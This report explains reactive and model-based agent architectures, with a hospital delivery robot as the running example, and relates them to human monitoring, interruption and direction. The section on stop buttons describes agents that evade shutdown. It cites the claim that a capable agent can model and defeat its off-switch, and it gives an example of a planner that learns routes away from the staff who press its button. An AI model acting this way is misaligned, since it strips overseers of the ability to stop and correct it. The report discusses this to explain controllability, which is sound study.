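# Reactive and Model-Based Agent Architectures and What Each Means for Human Control

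## What an agent architecture is and what controlling an agent involves

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat is an agent, and so is a language model that books flights. Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, defines an agent's architecture as a description of its modules and how they work together. These modules turn what the agent senses into what it does. This report compares two designs. A reactive agent goes straight from sensing to acting, while a model-based agent first predicts what its possible actions would lead to. The choice between them affects speed, cost and performance, and also how well people can watch the agent, stop it and give it something else to do.

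### The loop of sensing and acting

Every agent runs a loop. Sensors take a reading, the agent chooses an action, motors or software carry it out, the surroundings change, and the sensors take a new reading. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the same cycle for a language model in conversation. A user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, the model responds with a question about whether morning or afternoon suits, and the user's answer becomes part of the next input.

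A hospital delivery robot can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary. It carries medicine along the corridors from the pharmacy to the wards. Its sensors are a laser scanner and a camera, and it acts through motorised wheels. Staff can press a red stop button on its lid or send it a new destination from a screen at the nurses' station. Hospitals already use similar robots. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes the Zhisaila C2, which drives preprogrammed routes at 2.0 metres per second after staff load bags of infusion into separate boxes and enter the destination on a screen. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes the TUG. Pharmacy staff summon it, enter the order of deliveries and load it, and nurses unload it when it arrives.

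The state is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, what it is carrying, which doors are open and who is in the corridor. The robot never has access to the full state, only to sensor readings, which do not show a person behind a closed door. An action is anything the agent can do in one turn of the loop, such as driving forward, turning or braking.

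A policy is the rule, written or learned, that gives the agent's action for each situation. In its most general form, which lecture slides from Carleton University write as F: P\* → A, it maps every possible history of sensor readings (P\*) to an action (A). In principle, a designer could write this function as a table, but even with only ten possible readings, a table covering histories of up to twenty readings would need more than 10²⁰ rows. Real agents need more compact machinery to produce the right action in each situation, and that machinery is the architecture. Two robots can therefore have the same policy but quite different architectures. Someone watching them could not tell them apart, but an engineer who inspected them would find a short list of rules in one and a route planner in the other.

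Writers often confuse reward with utility. A reward is a score that a learning algorithm receives after the agent acts. The robot's designers might give it 10 points for a delivery and subtract 1 for each minute on the way, so a six-minute trip earns 4. An agent can learn from these scores without predicting any outcomes. A utility is a score for how good an outcome is by the agent's own measure. The agent can apply it to outcomes that have not happened yet, and can use it to compare them without learning anything. The two overlap because many designers of learning agents define the utility of a course of events as the sum of the rewards along it.

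### Two designs

A reactive agent maps its current input directly to an action, with little or no memory and without predicting consequences. As a reactive agent, the delivery robot might follow a few rules: brake if anything is within half a metre, turn left at the marker for the destination ward, otherwise drive on. Müller describes such agents as having at most a very simple internal representation of the world and as tightly coupling perception and action. Their best-known precursor is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, which stacks simple behaviours in layers.

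A model-based agent chooses what to do by consulting a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from a given state and action. At a junction, the model-based delivery robot compares two routes before it moves. It predicts that the lift would get it to the ward in four minutes unless there is a queue, and that the long corridor would take five minutes with no such risk. The fullest version, the decision-theoretic agent, compares actions by expected utility, which weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability.

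These two architectures are extremes, and most real systems lie between them. Slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, rank agents from simple to complex: lookup tables, rules without memory, agents with memory, agents with goals, agents with utilities. A robot that remembers a blocked corridor but predicts nothing is no longer purely reactive. Textbooks also describe a "model-based reflex agent", which uses an internal model to estimate the parts of the present it cannot see and then picks its action by rule. Despite its name, this agent does not predict what its action will lead to. In the lecture slides *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, Wooldridge reports that many researchers think neither a completely reactive nor a completely deliberative design is suitable for building agents. For example, *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded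 hospital environments* lists predictive avoidance of people among the needs of a transport robot. That requires at least a small model of where people are about to walk, but the robot also needs a brake that works immediately when the prediction is wrong.

### Monitoring, interrupting and directing

Controllability is how well people can monitor, interrupt and direct an agent. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines it similarly, as the property that lets a controller, usually an authorised human, intervene in how the system functions. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The first condition corresponds to monitoring, and the second covers both interrupting and directing. These two abilities are better treated separately, because stopping a machine and giving it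 a different task use different parts of it.

Monitoring means seeing what the agent does and what it will do. A dot on a floor plan shows where a delivery robot is, but it is harder to show whether the robot will turn towards the lift or the children's ward, and for some designs nobody can tell in advance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish a record that lets people reconstruct an agent's actions from an account that lets them understand those actions. They also want monitoring to run independently of the agent. If the robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, for example, it will report the wrong position, but a ceiling camera will still show where it is.

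Interrupting an agent means stopping it or overriding the action it has chosen. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes pausing or stopping an agent from taking over, where the user assumes direct control of the task, and adds that much depends on what happens to actions already under way. For example, a robot that stops with its front wheels in a lift blocks the lift. Bengio and colleagues also count reversing an agent's actions as part of interruptibility, since stopping a robot does not remove the wrong medicine it has already left on a bedside table.

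Directing an agent means changing its goal, such as its destination, or its limits. A limit might bar the agent from one corridor at night or from carrying certain loads. The TUG robots, for example, carried most medicines but no controlled drugs or medicines that a patient needed immediately. People who work with agents put a good deal of effort into directing them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that oversight involved controlling and steering as well as reviewing and monitoring. Some of it took place before the agent started, when developers revised its plan, and they did little monitoring in real time.

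Other papers describe control differently. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody is sending it control signals. Without the second condition, a delivery robot that could not move might count as highly controllable. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists five ways of giving people authority over a robot, ranging from approval before every action, through interruption and takeover, to review after the event. A hospital that relied only on review after the event would have only delayed monitoring.

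People can have some of these three abilities without the others. Suppose the delivery robot's button cuts power to the wheels, and a neural network trained on thousands of hours of corridor driving chooses its moves. Anyone can stop this robot, but they can't predict which way it will turn at the next junction. If the robot follows preprogrammed routes instead, staff can trace tomorrow's deliveries on a floor plan, but when a ward moves to the new wing, they may have to wait for a technician to draw a route there. Or the robot might display its whole plan and accept any destination, but receive its stop signal over a wireless network that drops out in the lifts. Asking which of these robots is the most controllable makes little sense without specifying which ability matters.

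Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment, which is the training of a system to follow human preferences and safety rules. They argue that a system can be safe on average and still fail to stop when told to. For example, a robot that takes a sensible route on 999 of 1,000 trips still needs a stop button for the trip when it doesn't.

### The other meaning of controllability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has an older property of the same name. A system is controllable in that sense if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the one to the other in finite time. The delivery robot in a straight corridor is a small example. Let *p* be its position and *v* its speed, and let the motors add an amount *u* to the speed at each tick of a clock:

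next *p* = *p* + *v*

next *v* = *v* + *u*

Suppose the robot is at rest at position 0 and should come to rest at position 5. An input of 5 followed by an input of −5 achieves this. After the first tick the speed is 5 and the position is still 0, and after the second the position is 5 and the speed is 0. Two suitable inputs exist for every other start and target, so the system is controllable. In a linear system, the next state is *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is a state of *n* numbers and *u* is the input. Any such system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, which means that the inputs can push the state in every direction, given enough ticks. For the robot, *B* is (0, 1) and *AB* is (1, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, as required.

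The nurses can't learn anything about their button from this result, because the inputs *u* come from the robot's own motor controller. The robot would pass the test even without a button, while a trolley that people can stop but not steer would fail it.

The two meanings are closer for language models, because their inputs do come from people. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a dialogue as a control system whose inputs are the user's prompts. It examines which measurable results, such as the length or formality of a text, a user can reach from a given opening, and it calls a model controllable on a set of results if the user can reach all of them from every opening. Language and image models seldom met this standard, even on simple tasks. This is rather sobering evidence about whether people can direct these models, but it does not bear on whether people can stop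 them. Even meeting the standard would show only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a person could find it in time.

### Whether a stop works, and whether the agent avoids it

People discussing off-switches often confuse two questions. The physical question is whether the machine halts soon enough, and in a safe condition, when someone presses the button. The behavioural question is whether the agent acts in ways that stop the button from working or keep people from reaching it.

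Whether pressing a stop button physically stops a machine is an ordinary engineering question. At 2.0 metres per second, a machine travels another metre along a corridor if its brakes engage half a second after the press. ISO/IEC use the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, and list lost communication, defects, limited resources and security as causes. For software agents, the main difficulty is speed. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not always be effective for agents that act faster than people can follow or take steps that nobody can undo. Even a working button needs somebody to press it. In February 2026, a man lay caught at the foot of an escalator near Boston while riders walked past a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days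 later (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

Unlike escalators, however, some agents can work against their stop buttons. As Perez puts it, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. An agent can also avoid being stopped without modeling the button at all. Suppose the staff on one ward press a delivery robot's stop button several times a day because the robot gets in the way of beds. Each press makes a delivery late. A route planner that penalizes lateness and has a record of where delays occur will begin to send the robot down another corridor. The button still works, but the staff most likely to press it no longer have the chance.

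A technician can check how well the stop button works by pressing it and measuring how far the robot rolls. That test can't show whether the robot avoids the button, because avoidance prevents the presses from happening. Detecting avoidance requires comparing the robot's routes before and after the interruptions began. Better brakes and wiring won't fix it either; the designers have to change what the robot's choices depend on. Whether a robot can develop this behavior depends on its architecture. A robot that runs on three fixed rules about obstacles and ward markers cannot work out a detour around the button, but a robot that learns from experience might pick up the detour as a habit without predicting anything.

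## How reactive, behaviour-based agents work

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s ran their software as a pipeline. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists the usual stages: sensing, turning the sensor data into a representation of the world, planning, carrying out the plan, and controlling the motors. In a delivery robot, for example, scanner readings update a floor map, a planner finds a route across the map, and other software converts the route into wheel rotations. Brooks objected that engineers have to build every stage before the robot can move. If they later improve one stage, they must either keep its connections exactly as they were or rework the neighbouring stages. Such projects also tended to postpone handling moving objects to a later phase, which they never reached.

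### Layers, modules and wires

Brooks divided the robot by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0), through wandering about (level 1) and heading for distant places that look reachable (level 2), up to reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly (level 7). Engineers first build a complete control system for level 0, debug it and never alter it again. They then add a layer on top for each higher level in turn. Brooks planned to add maps and route planning at level 3, but in 1986 his robot had only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

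Each layer consists of modules that are small finite-state machines. A module is always in one of a fixed number of states, and incoming messages move it from one state to another. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules run in parallel, without shared memory or synchronization. An input line holds only the latest message, so earlier messages often get lost. This does little harm when a new sensor reading is about to arrive.

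A higher layer takes control through two kinds of wire. A suppressing wire ends at the input of a lower module, where it briefly replaces the usual message with its own. An inhibiting wire ends at an output and blocks it. The lower layer keeps working as before and does not detect the takeover. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a version in which one message keeps control for only two ticks of a clock that typically ticks every 0.04 seconds, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashes or falls behind, the lower layer regains control in under a tenth of a second.

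Brooks's 1986 robot, later named Allen, carried a ring of twelve sonars. Its level 0 treated each detected object as a force pushing the robot away and added these forces together. If the combined force was large, the robot moved in that direction, and if something was directly ahead, it stopped. Left alone, it found an open space and stayed there until somebody came near. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. Level 1 chose a new random heading about every ten seconds and adjusted it to avoid obstacles. The robot hit nothing in several hours of running, although Brooks admits that the people around it had been careful to move slowly.

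### The delivery robot in three layers

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has three such layers: avoid obstacles, follow the corridor, and head for a beacon, a lamp hanging from the ceiling of the destination ward. Every obstacle pushes the robot away with a force of 1/*d*², where *d* is its distance in metres. A desired heading pulls the robot with a force of 1. A steering module adds the pushes to the pull and drives the robot in the resulting direction, unless the total is below 0.1.

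With only the bottom layer running, the robot stands in the pharmacy until someone wheels a bed towards it, then moves out of the way. The middle layer adds a heading along the corridor. Repulsion from the two walls balances, so the robot keeps to the middle, but with only these two layers it would roll past the ward to the end of the building. When the top layer's camera picks up the lamp 30 degrees to the left, the layer sends that direction to the steering module. The new direction suppresses the corridor heading, and the robot turns left.

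The robot can get past obstacles without having a plan for them. Suppose a porter now steps out on the right. The push from that side grows and shifts the total to the left, so the robot steers around the porter while the top layer keeps sending the direction of the lamp. Further on, a tall trolley hides the lamp. The top layer stops sending a direction and no longer suppresses corridor-following, so the robot follows the corridor until the lamp reappears.

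The same rules can trap the robot. Suppose an alcove opens off the corridor just before the ward, with a chest-high partition at its far end, and the camera can see the lamp over the top. The robot drives in. Two metres from the partition, the push is 0.25 and the total is still 0.75 towards the lamp. At 1.05 metres the push is about 0.91, the total drops below 0.1, and the robot stops. To reach the way out, six metres behind it, the robot would have to move away from the lamp for a while, and no layer produces that heading. A robot that compared the two routes in advance would have driven past the alcove, but this one can't compare them because it doesn't predict where either route ends.

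Brooks's own robot got stuck in this way when a sonar error placed its goal beyond a wall. The pull toward the goal and the push from the wall nearly cancelled, so the robot sat still. Another module got it moving again by starting a fresh scan for open space whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds. Similarly, after five idle seconds, the delivery robot could ignore the lamp for twenty seconds and follow the wall. That gets it out of the alcove, but once the twenty seconds are up, the camera detects the lamp over the partition again, and the robot may drive straight back in. To avoid that, it would have to store some information about the alcove.

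### The world as its own best model

Brooks defended the lack of a stored model on principle, with the 1990 slogan that "the world is its own best model". He argued that a robot should look at its surroundings whenever it needs to know something, because they contain every detail and are never out of date. The argument holds only if sensing takes few resources, stored models go out of date, and higher intelligence can develop from this kind of interaction.

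A robot can manage with very little sensing if its task depends on only a few features of its surroundings. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. Herbert, a larger robot, collected empty soda cans from people's desks even though its behaviours sent each other no messages. One behaviour drove the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm began to move when wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

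In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) grants that a well-chosen cue can replace a great deal of processing. A robot might recognise every door in a building by two corners in the right relation to each other, but only as long as the robot stays upright and nobody fits a different kind of door. Bryson and Stein, who build reactive systems themselves, raise a more basic difficulty in *Modularity and Design in Reactive Intelligence*. They argue that nearly all perception is ambiguous and that a robot needs past experience to interpret it. It may need to remember the last half second to dismiss a false sonar echo, and the last half minute to get round an object that it has bumped into but that its sonar misses. It may need several days of experience to learn its way about. If they are right, a robot that stores nothing will often misread what is in front of it.

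A floor map shows a corridor as it was at the last update, so a plan based on it can fail if someone has since parked a bed there. The robot Herbert had no such model to go out of date. If a person held a can between the robot's fingers, it would take the can and retract its arm, just as if it had found the can on a desk.

But some tasks concern things that an agent cannot sense at the time. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called these tasks representation-hungry. They also used the term for tasks about things that can be sensed but share no common look or sound, such as the pope's belongings. In one of their examples, macaques avoid fights with animals that they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she is likely to take her groomer's side. They do this long after the grooming has ended, so they seem to need some inner record of it. The delivery robot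 has to act on something it cannot sense when a ward will need insulin at six and the pharmacy closes at five, because nothing in the corridor at half past four indicates that it should hurry.

Clark and Toribio argued that Brooks's robots had never attempted such tasks, so their success proved little about intelligence in general. They did not claim that the tasks are impossible without representations. Facchin replies in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that the challenge wrongly assumes the information for these tasks is usually missing from the environment. For instance, the pharmacy may well have its closing time on the door. This is a fair point about people, who fill their surroundings with notices, lists and calendars. It helps the robot less, because a robot that first reads the notice at ten past five is too late to collect the insulin.

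Brooks used evolution to support his claim that higher intelligence can grow out of interaction. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, he inferred that they must be the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. His 1991 paper *Intelligence Without Reason* also uses evolution to argue for studying intelligence from the bottom up. The dates could equally be read as showing that symbols were the breakthrough, after which everything sped up. Brooks considered this reading and answered that robots that reasoned with symbols did worse in the real world than his own.

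That answer is weaker than it looks, because the robots he had in mind were wandering, following walls and picking up cans. Kirsh expects reactive designs to do well at such tasks, but doesn't think this proves that the same method leads to planning a journey or taking advice. The evidence from brains is mixed too. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, report that a rat without its cerebral cortex still searches for food, shivers when cold and fights when attacked, if clumsily. Its lower layers evidently work without the top one, as they do in a subsumption robot. But Prescott and colleagues also argue that vertebrates have a central device for choosing between behaviours, the basal ganglia, and that layered robots might need something similar. Brooks himself listed combining more than a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.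 *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply, questions whether the interaction has to be physical. It proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, and language-model agents now work in them.

Only a narrower version of Brooks's argument holds, and Kirsh states its condition well. An agent does not need to look ahead if its present surroundings contain enough cues for it to choose an action that will do no irreversible harm later. An open corridor meets this condition, but the alcove does not, because its most prominent cue leads into the trap.

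### Agents that keep state: Toto

Many readers thought Brooks opposed all internal representation. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks's later complaint about this criticism. Kirsh points out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry many signals that vary with edges, walls and hand movements, and on a broad definition these signals are already representations. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that these robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ from it in having no central control.

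Jones (2011), summarising a 1997 paper by the roboticist Maja Matarić, traces the difference between reactive and behaviour-based agents to internal state. Reactive systems have almost no internal state, so their designers have to foresee every pairing of condition and response. Behaviour-based systems can store and change state, but they spread it over many behaviours instead of keeping it in one place.

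Matarić's robot Toto shows that a behaviour-based agent can build a map. It had twelve sonars and a compass, and *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990) describes its three layers of competence. The lowest was a set of reflex-like rules that together made the robot follow walls. The middle layer used the robot's movement to detect landmarks such as walls and corridors. For example, if the robot had gone straight for some time with something on both sides, it was probably in a corridor. The top layer built the map as a network of behaviours, adding one for each new landmark and linking those for neighbouring landmarks. The behaviour that best matched the robot's current surroundings became the most active.

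A person chose a destination by pressing a button on the robot. The behaviour for that landmark then sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs, adding up the distances. Suppose the delivery robot has such a map and is at the pharmacy, and its destination is the ward. One signal from the ward arrives through the east corridor with a total distance of 12 + 8 = 20 metres, and another arrives through the west corridor with 9 + 15 = 24 metres. The robot heads east because that route is shorter. It stores only the next landmark, not the full route, and at each landmark the continuing signals indicate where to go next.

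Matarić reports that when a robot like Toto cannot reach its goal, it detects the failure, updates the map and finds another route. If the east corridor is shut, it takes the 24-metre route by the west corridor, whereas the three-layer robot sat and waited in its alcove. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* offers modest evidence for this, describing more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, with a marker pen under the robot to record its path on the floor tiles.

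Toto combines reaction with prediction, although it has no planning module. Brooks's *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* treats planning as something an observer can see in the whole system rather than as a separate component. Each link in Toto's map amounts to a prediction that following a particular corridor leads to a particular landmark, and the robot uses these links to choose between routes. In that respect, it already consults a small world model. An agent can therefore predict without a central planner, and the lack of a module labelled "planner" does not prove to an inspector that the agent does not plan.

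### Behaviour trees

Few engineers now wire up suppression and inhibition by hand. Developers in games and robotics often organise simple behaviours in a behaviour tree, a structure that game developers made popular in the 2000s, notably with *Halo 2*. The leaves of the tree are conditions to check and actions to perform, and the branching nodes above them determine which leaf runs.

The tree runs on ticks. Several times a second, the root sends a signal down the tree, and every node that receives it answers with success, failure or running, the last meaning that it needs more time. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed. A fallback node also goes from left to right, but stops at the first child that succeeds or is still running, and fails only if all of them fail. So a sequence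 means "do all of these in order", and a fallback means "try these until one works". For the delivery robot, a small tree might look like this, with left to right written as top to bottom:

- Sequence: deliver the medicine
  - Fallback: keep clear of obstacles
    - Condition: is the path clear?
    - Action: brake
  - Fallback: get to the ward
    - Condition: at the ward?
    - Sequence: use the beacon
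      - Condition: is the lamp in view?
      - Action: drive towards the lamp
    - Action: follow the corridor
  - Action: unlock the lid

On the first tick the path is clear, so the upper fallback succeeds and the tick moves on to the lower one. The robot is not at the ward and the lamp is not in view, so the tick reaches "follow the corridor" and ends there when that action returns "running". When the lamp comes into view a few ticks later, "drive towards the lamp" returns "running" instead, and the tree cancels the corridor-following. Then a child runs out in front of the robot. "Is the path clear?" fails, "brake" returns "running", and the tick ends before reaching the driving actions. Once the robot reaches the ward, both fallbacks succeed and the lid unlocks.

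Bryson and Stein's reactive plans work in much the same way. Each plan is a short list of rules in order of priority, and the agent carries out the highest one whose condition holds. In their example, an agent has to pick up a blue block that has a red block on top of it. If the agent is holding the blue block, it has finished. If it is holding anything else, it drops it. If it is looking at the stack with the blue block, it grasps the top block, and if a blue block is merely in view, it looks at it. The four rules produce a series of moves that is not written in the plan: look, grasp the red block, drop it, look again, grasp the blue block, finish. If the first grasp knocks the red block off, the series is shorter. A rule can also limit retries, so that the agent does not repeat a failing action for ever. In a behaviour tree, each rule would be a sequence of a condition and an action, and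 the whole list would be a fallback.

The main advantage of behaviour trees is modularity. Every node receives a tick and returns one of three results, so an engineer can replace "follow the corridor" with a better version, or move the whole "get to the ward" branch to another robot, without changing anything else. Subsumption is less modular because a new layer connects to wires inside the old ones, and its designer has to know what those wires carry. A single large finite-state machine is even less modular because each new state may need transitions to and from all the others. With ten states, it can have up to 90 one-way transitions. The regular structure of behaviour trees also helps engineers verify them.

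The order of the nodes still needs care. Suppose the hospital puts a new condition, "is the stop button released?", at the start of the delivery sequence. When somebody presses the button, the condition fails on the next tick and no driving action runs, so the robot stops, provided that its motors cut out when they receive no command. But some software offers sequences with memory, which save time by resuming at the child that was running. Such a sequence would not check the button again until the current action had finished, so the robot would keep driving to the ward with the button pressed. The diagram of the tree might look almost the same in both cases.

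Behaviour trees do not by themselves give an agent foresight. The tree above would take the robot into the alcove, just as the three layers did. But an action in a tree can be any program, and many robots use trees that include a route planner. In Nav2, the navigation software for the widely used robotics framework ROS 2, the default tree calls a planner about once a second for a new path, which the robot then follows. If that fails, the tree runs through a set of recovery actions, such as turning on the spot, waiting and backing up.

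## How model-based, decision-theoretic agents work

The route planner that Nav2 calls once a second needs a map to predict where each path leads and a numerical score to compare the paths. A decision-theoretic agent applies the same idea to actions with uncertain results, which it compares by expected utility.

### Markov decision processes

Engineers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard definition, which has these ingredients:

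- *S*, the set of possible states
- *A*, the set of possible actions
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward that the agent can expect straight away for taking action *a* in state *s*
- γ (gamma), a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

*T* is the world model. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the past matters, the designer has to include its effect in the state. For example, if the robot's battery has been draining all morning, the state has to include the battery's charge.

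The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, with a reward *n* steps away multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts as about 5.9. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and counts only the immediate reward of its next action. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting has the same effect as a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of the run ending at each step.

The delivery robot's choice at a junction is a small example. The short corridor takes 4 minutes if it is clear. If something blocks it, the trip takes 12 minutes, because the robot has to wait for a porter to move the obstacle. The long corridor always takes 7 minutes. Suppose that the short corridor has an obstacle in it on 30% of trips and that each minute costs the robot one point of reward. The expected times are:

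Short corridor: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 minutes

Long corridor: 7 minutes

The robot takes the short corridor, although it will arrive five minutes later than it would by the long one if the short one is blocked. It would switch to the long corridor if the chance of a blockage rose above 37.5%, where both routes average 7 minutes.

The choice depends on the utility function as much as on the model. Suppose all that matters is whether a medicine arrives within ten minutes. The short corridor meets that deadline on 70% of trips and the long one on every trip, so a robot with the same world model should take the long one.

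### The Bellman equation

On a longer journey, the value of a turning depends on the turnings after it. The Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, handles this by defining the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

*V*\*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*\*(*s*′) ]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s* if it always acts as well as possible. The sum Σ runs over every possible next state *s*′ and weights the value of each by its probability. Adding the immediate reward *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the worth of one action, and "max" picks the best action. Each state has its own equation, and if γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all.

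Value iteration is a standard way to find these values. It sets every value to 0, then repeatedly computes new values for all the states from the previous ones. In the junction example, γ can be 1 because every trip ends. After the first pass, the value of being in the short corridor is −4 if it is clear and −12 if it is blocked, and the value of being in the long corridor is −7. The junction's value is still 0, because entering a corridor carries no penalty and the previous values were all 0. In the second pass, the junction's value becomes −6.4, the larger of −6.4 and −7. The third pass changes nothing, so the calculation is finished.

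Larger problems settle more slowly, but the program can stop early with a known limit on how much reward it loses. If every value changed by less than ε in the last pass, a policy based on these values falls short of the best possible one by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.18 points of reward.

The calculation produces a policy, which specifies an action for every state. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast a policy with the traditional plan in artificial intelligence, a fixed sequence of actions that may rarely run as expected in an uncertain world. An engineer can compute the policy in advance and store the best action for each state in a table. A robot that only looks up its next move in this table is reactive when it acts, even though the engineer used a world model to compute the table.

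### When the agent cannot see the whole state

So far, the blockage has been a chance event settled when the robot enters the corridor. In reality, the bed is either already there or not, and the robot can't see which from the junction. A partially observable Markov decision process covers such cases by adding a set of possible observations and a function *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), which gives the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′.

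The agent now chooses its actions from a belief state *b*, which gives a probability for every possible state. Keeping only the most probable state would not be enough. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it simply settled on the fourth, it would have no reason to read the sign on the wall. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

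*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) splits the update into two steps. In the prediction step, which is the sum in the formula, the agent uses its world model to work out where the action has probably taken it. In the update step, it multiplies the probability of each possible state by how well that state explains the observation. Dividing by Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*), the overall probability of the observation, makes the results add up to 1.

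Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now probably in square 4, because if it had started in square 1 or 2, it would most likely have reached the goal by now.

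The delivery robot can update its belief about the short corridor in the same way. Suppose a sensor there reports 80% of real blockages and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the corridor is clear. In 100 trips there are 30 blockages, of which the sensor reports 24. On the other 70 trips it gives 7 false alarms. So 24 of its 31 reports are correct, and the chance of a blockage after a report is 24/31, or about 0.77. The short corridor then takes 4 + 8 × 0.77, or about 10.2 minutes on average, so the robot takes the long one. If the sensor reports nothing, the chance of a blockage falls to 6/69, or about 0.09, and the short corridor takes about 4.7 minutes on average.

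The sensor shortens the average trip from 6.4 minutes to about 5.4 (0.31 × 7 + 0.69 × 4.7). The robot should therefore wait at the junction for a reading if this takes less than a minute. It needs no separate rule about gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues treat asking a question or reading a sign like any other action, one that takes time and improves later choices.

They also note that this method looks odd at first, because the expected reward depends on the belief state and the agent therefore seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They reply that the beliefs come from a correct model and so match the true probabilities. Having a correct model is a strong condition. If the corridor sensor has failed but is still modeled as working, the robot will treat the lack of a signal as evidence that the corridor is clear and drive into one blockage after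 another.

### Limited horizons and replanning

Exact solutions soon become impractical as plans get longer. With two possible actions and two possible observations at every step, there are more than two billion five-step contingency plans. Most agents therefore find the best sequence of actions over a limited number of steps, carry out only the first action or the first few, take a new reading and plan again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

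Suppose the delivery robot has entered the short corridor, and after one minute its scanner detects a bed blocking the way. Waiting would take another 11 minutes, while turning back and using the long corridor would take 8 (1 to return and 7 for the long corridor). The robot turns back and arrives after 9 minutes instead of 12. If its planner had allowed for this option at the junction, it would have estimated the average time for the short corridor at 5.5 minutes rather than 6.4.

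Replanning corrects for surprises, but it does not make up for a planning horizon that is too short. The robot in the alcove can see the lamp over the partition, but it has to back up six metres to get out. If its planner looks only three metres ahead and scores each plan by the robot's final distance from the lamp, every plan for backing out scores worse than standing still. Replanning ten times a second produces the same result each time, so the robot stays as stuck as the reactive one was. To escape, it has to predict the whole detour.

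*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured this effect on sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the arm and the objects closest to a target. When it used the simulator itself as a perfect world model, which ruled out prediction errors, it succeeded in 92% of attempts at targets five steps away but only 41% at targets twenty steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded in 40% of attempts at twenty steps, so almost all of the failure at that distance came from the short horizon and the way the planner scored actions, rather than wrong predictions.

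With more distant goals, the robot using the learned model succeeded in 23% of attempts when it carried out a whole plan without looking again. Replanning raised this to 30%, and extending the planning horizon as far as the goal raised it to 47%. The best result, 76%, came from giving the planner nearby subgoals taken from an expert's demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that replanning alone helps only a little, at least for planners that score plans by distance. But the subgoals came from someone who already knew how to do the task, and a robot in a new building would not have them.

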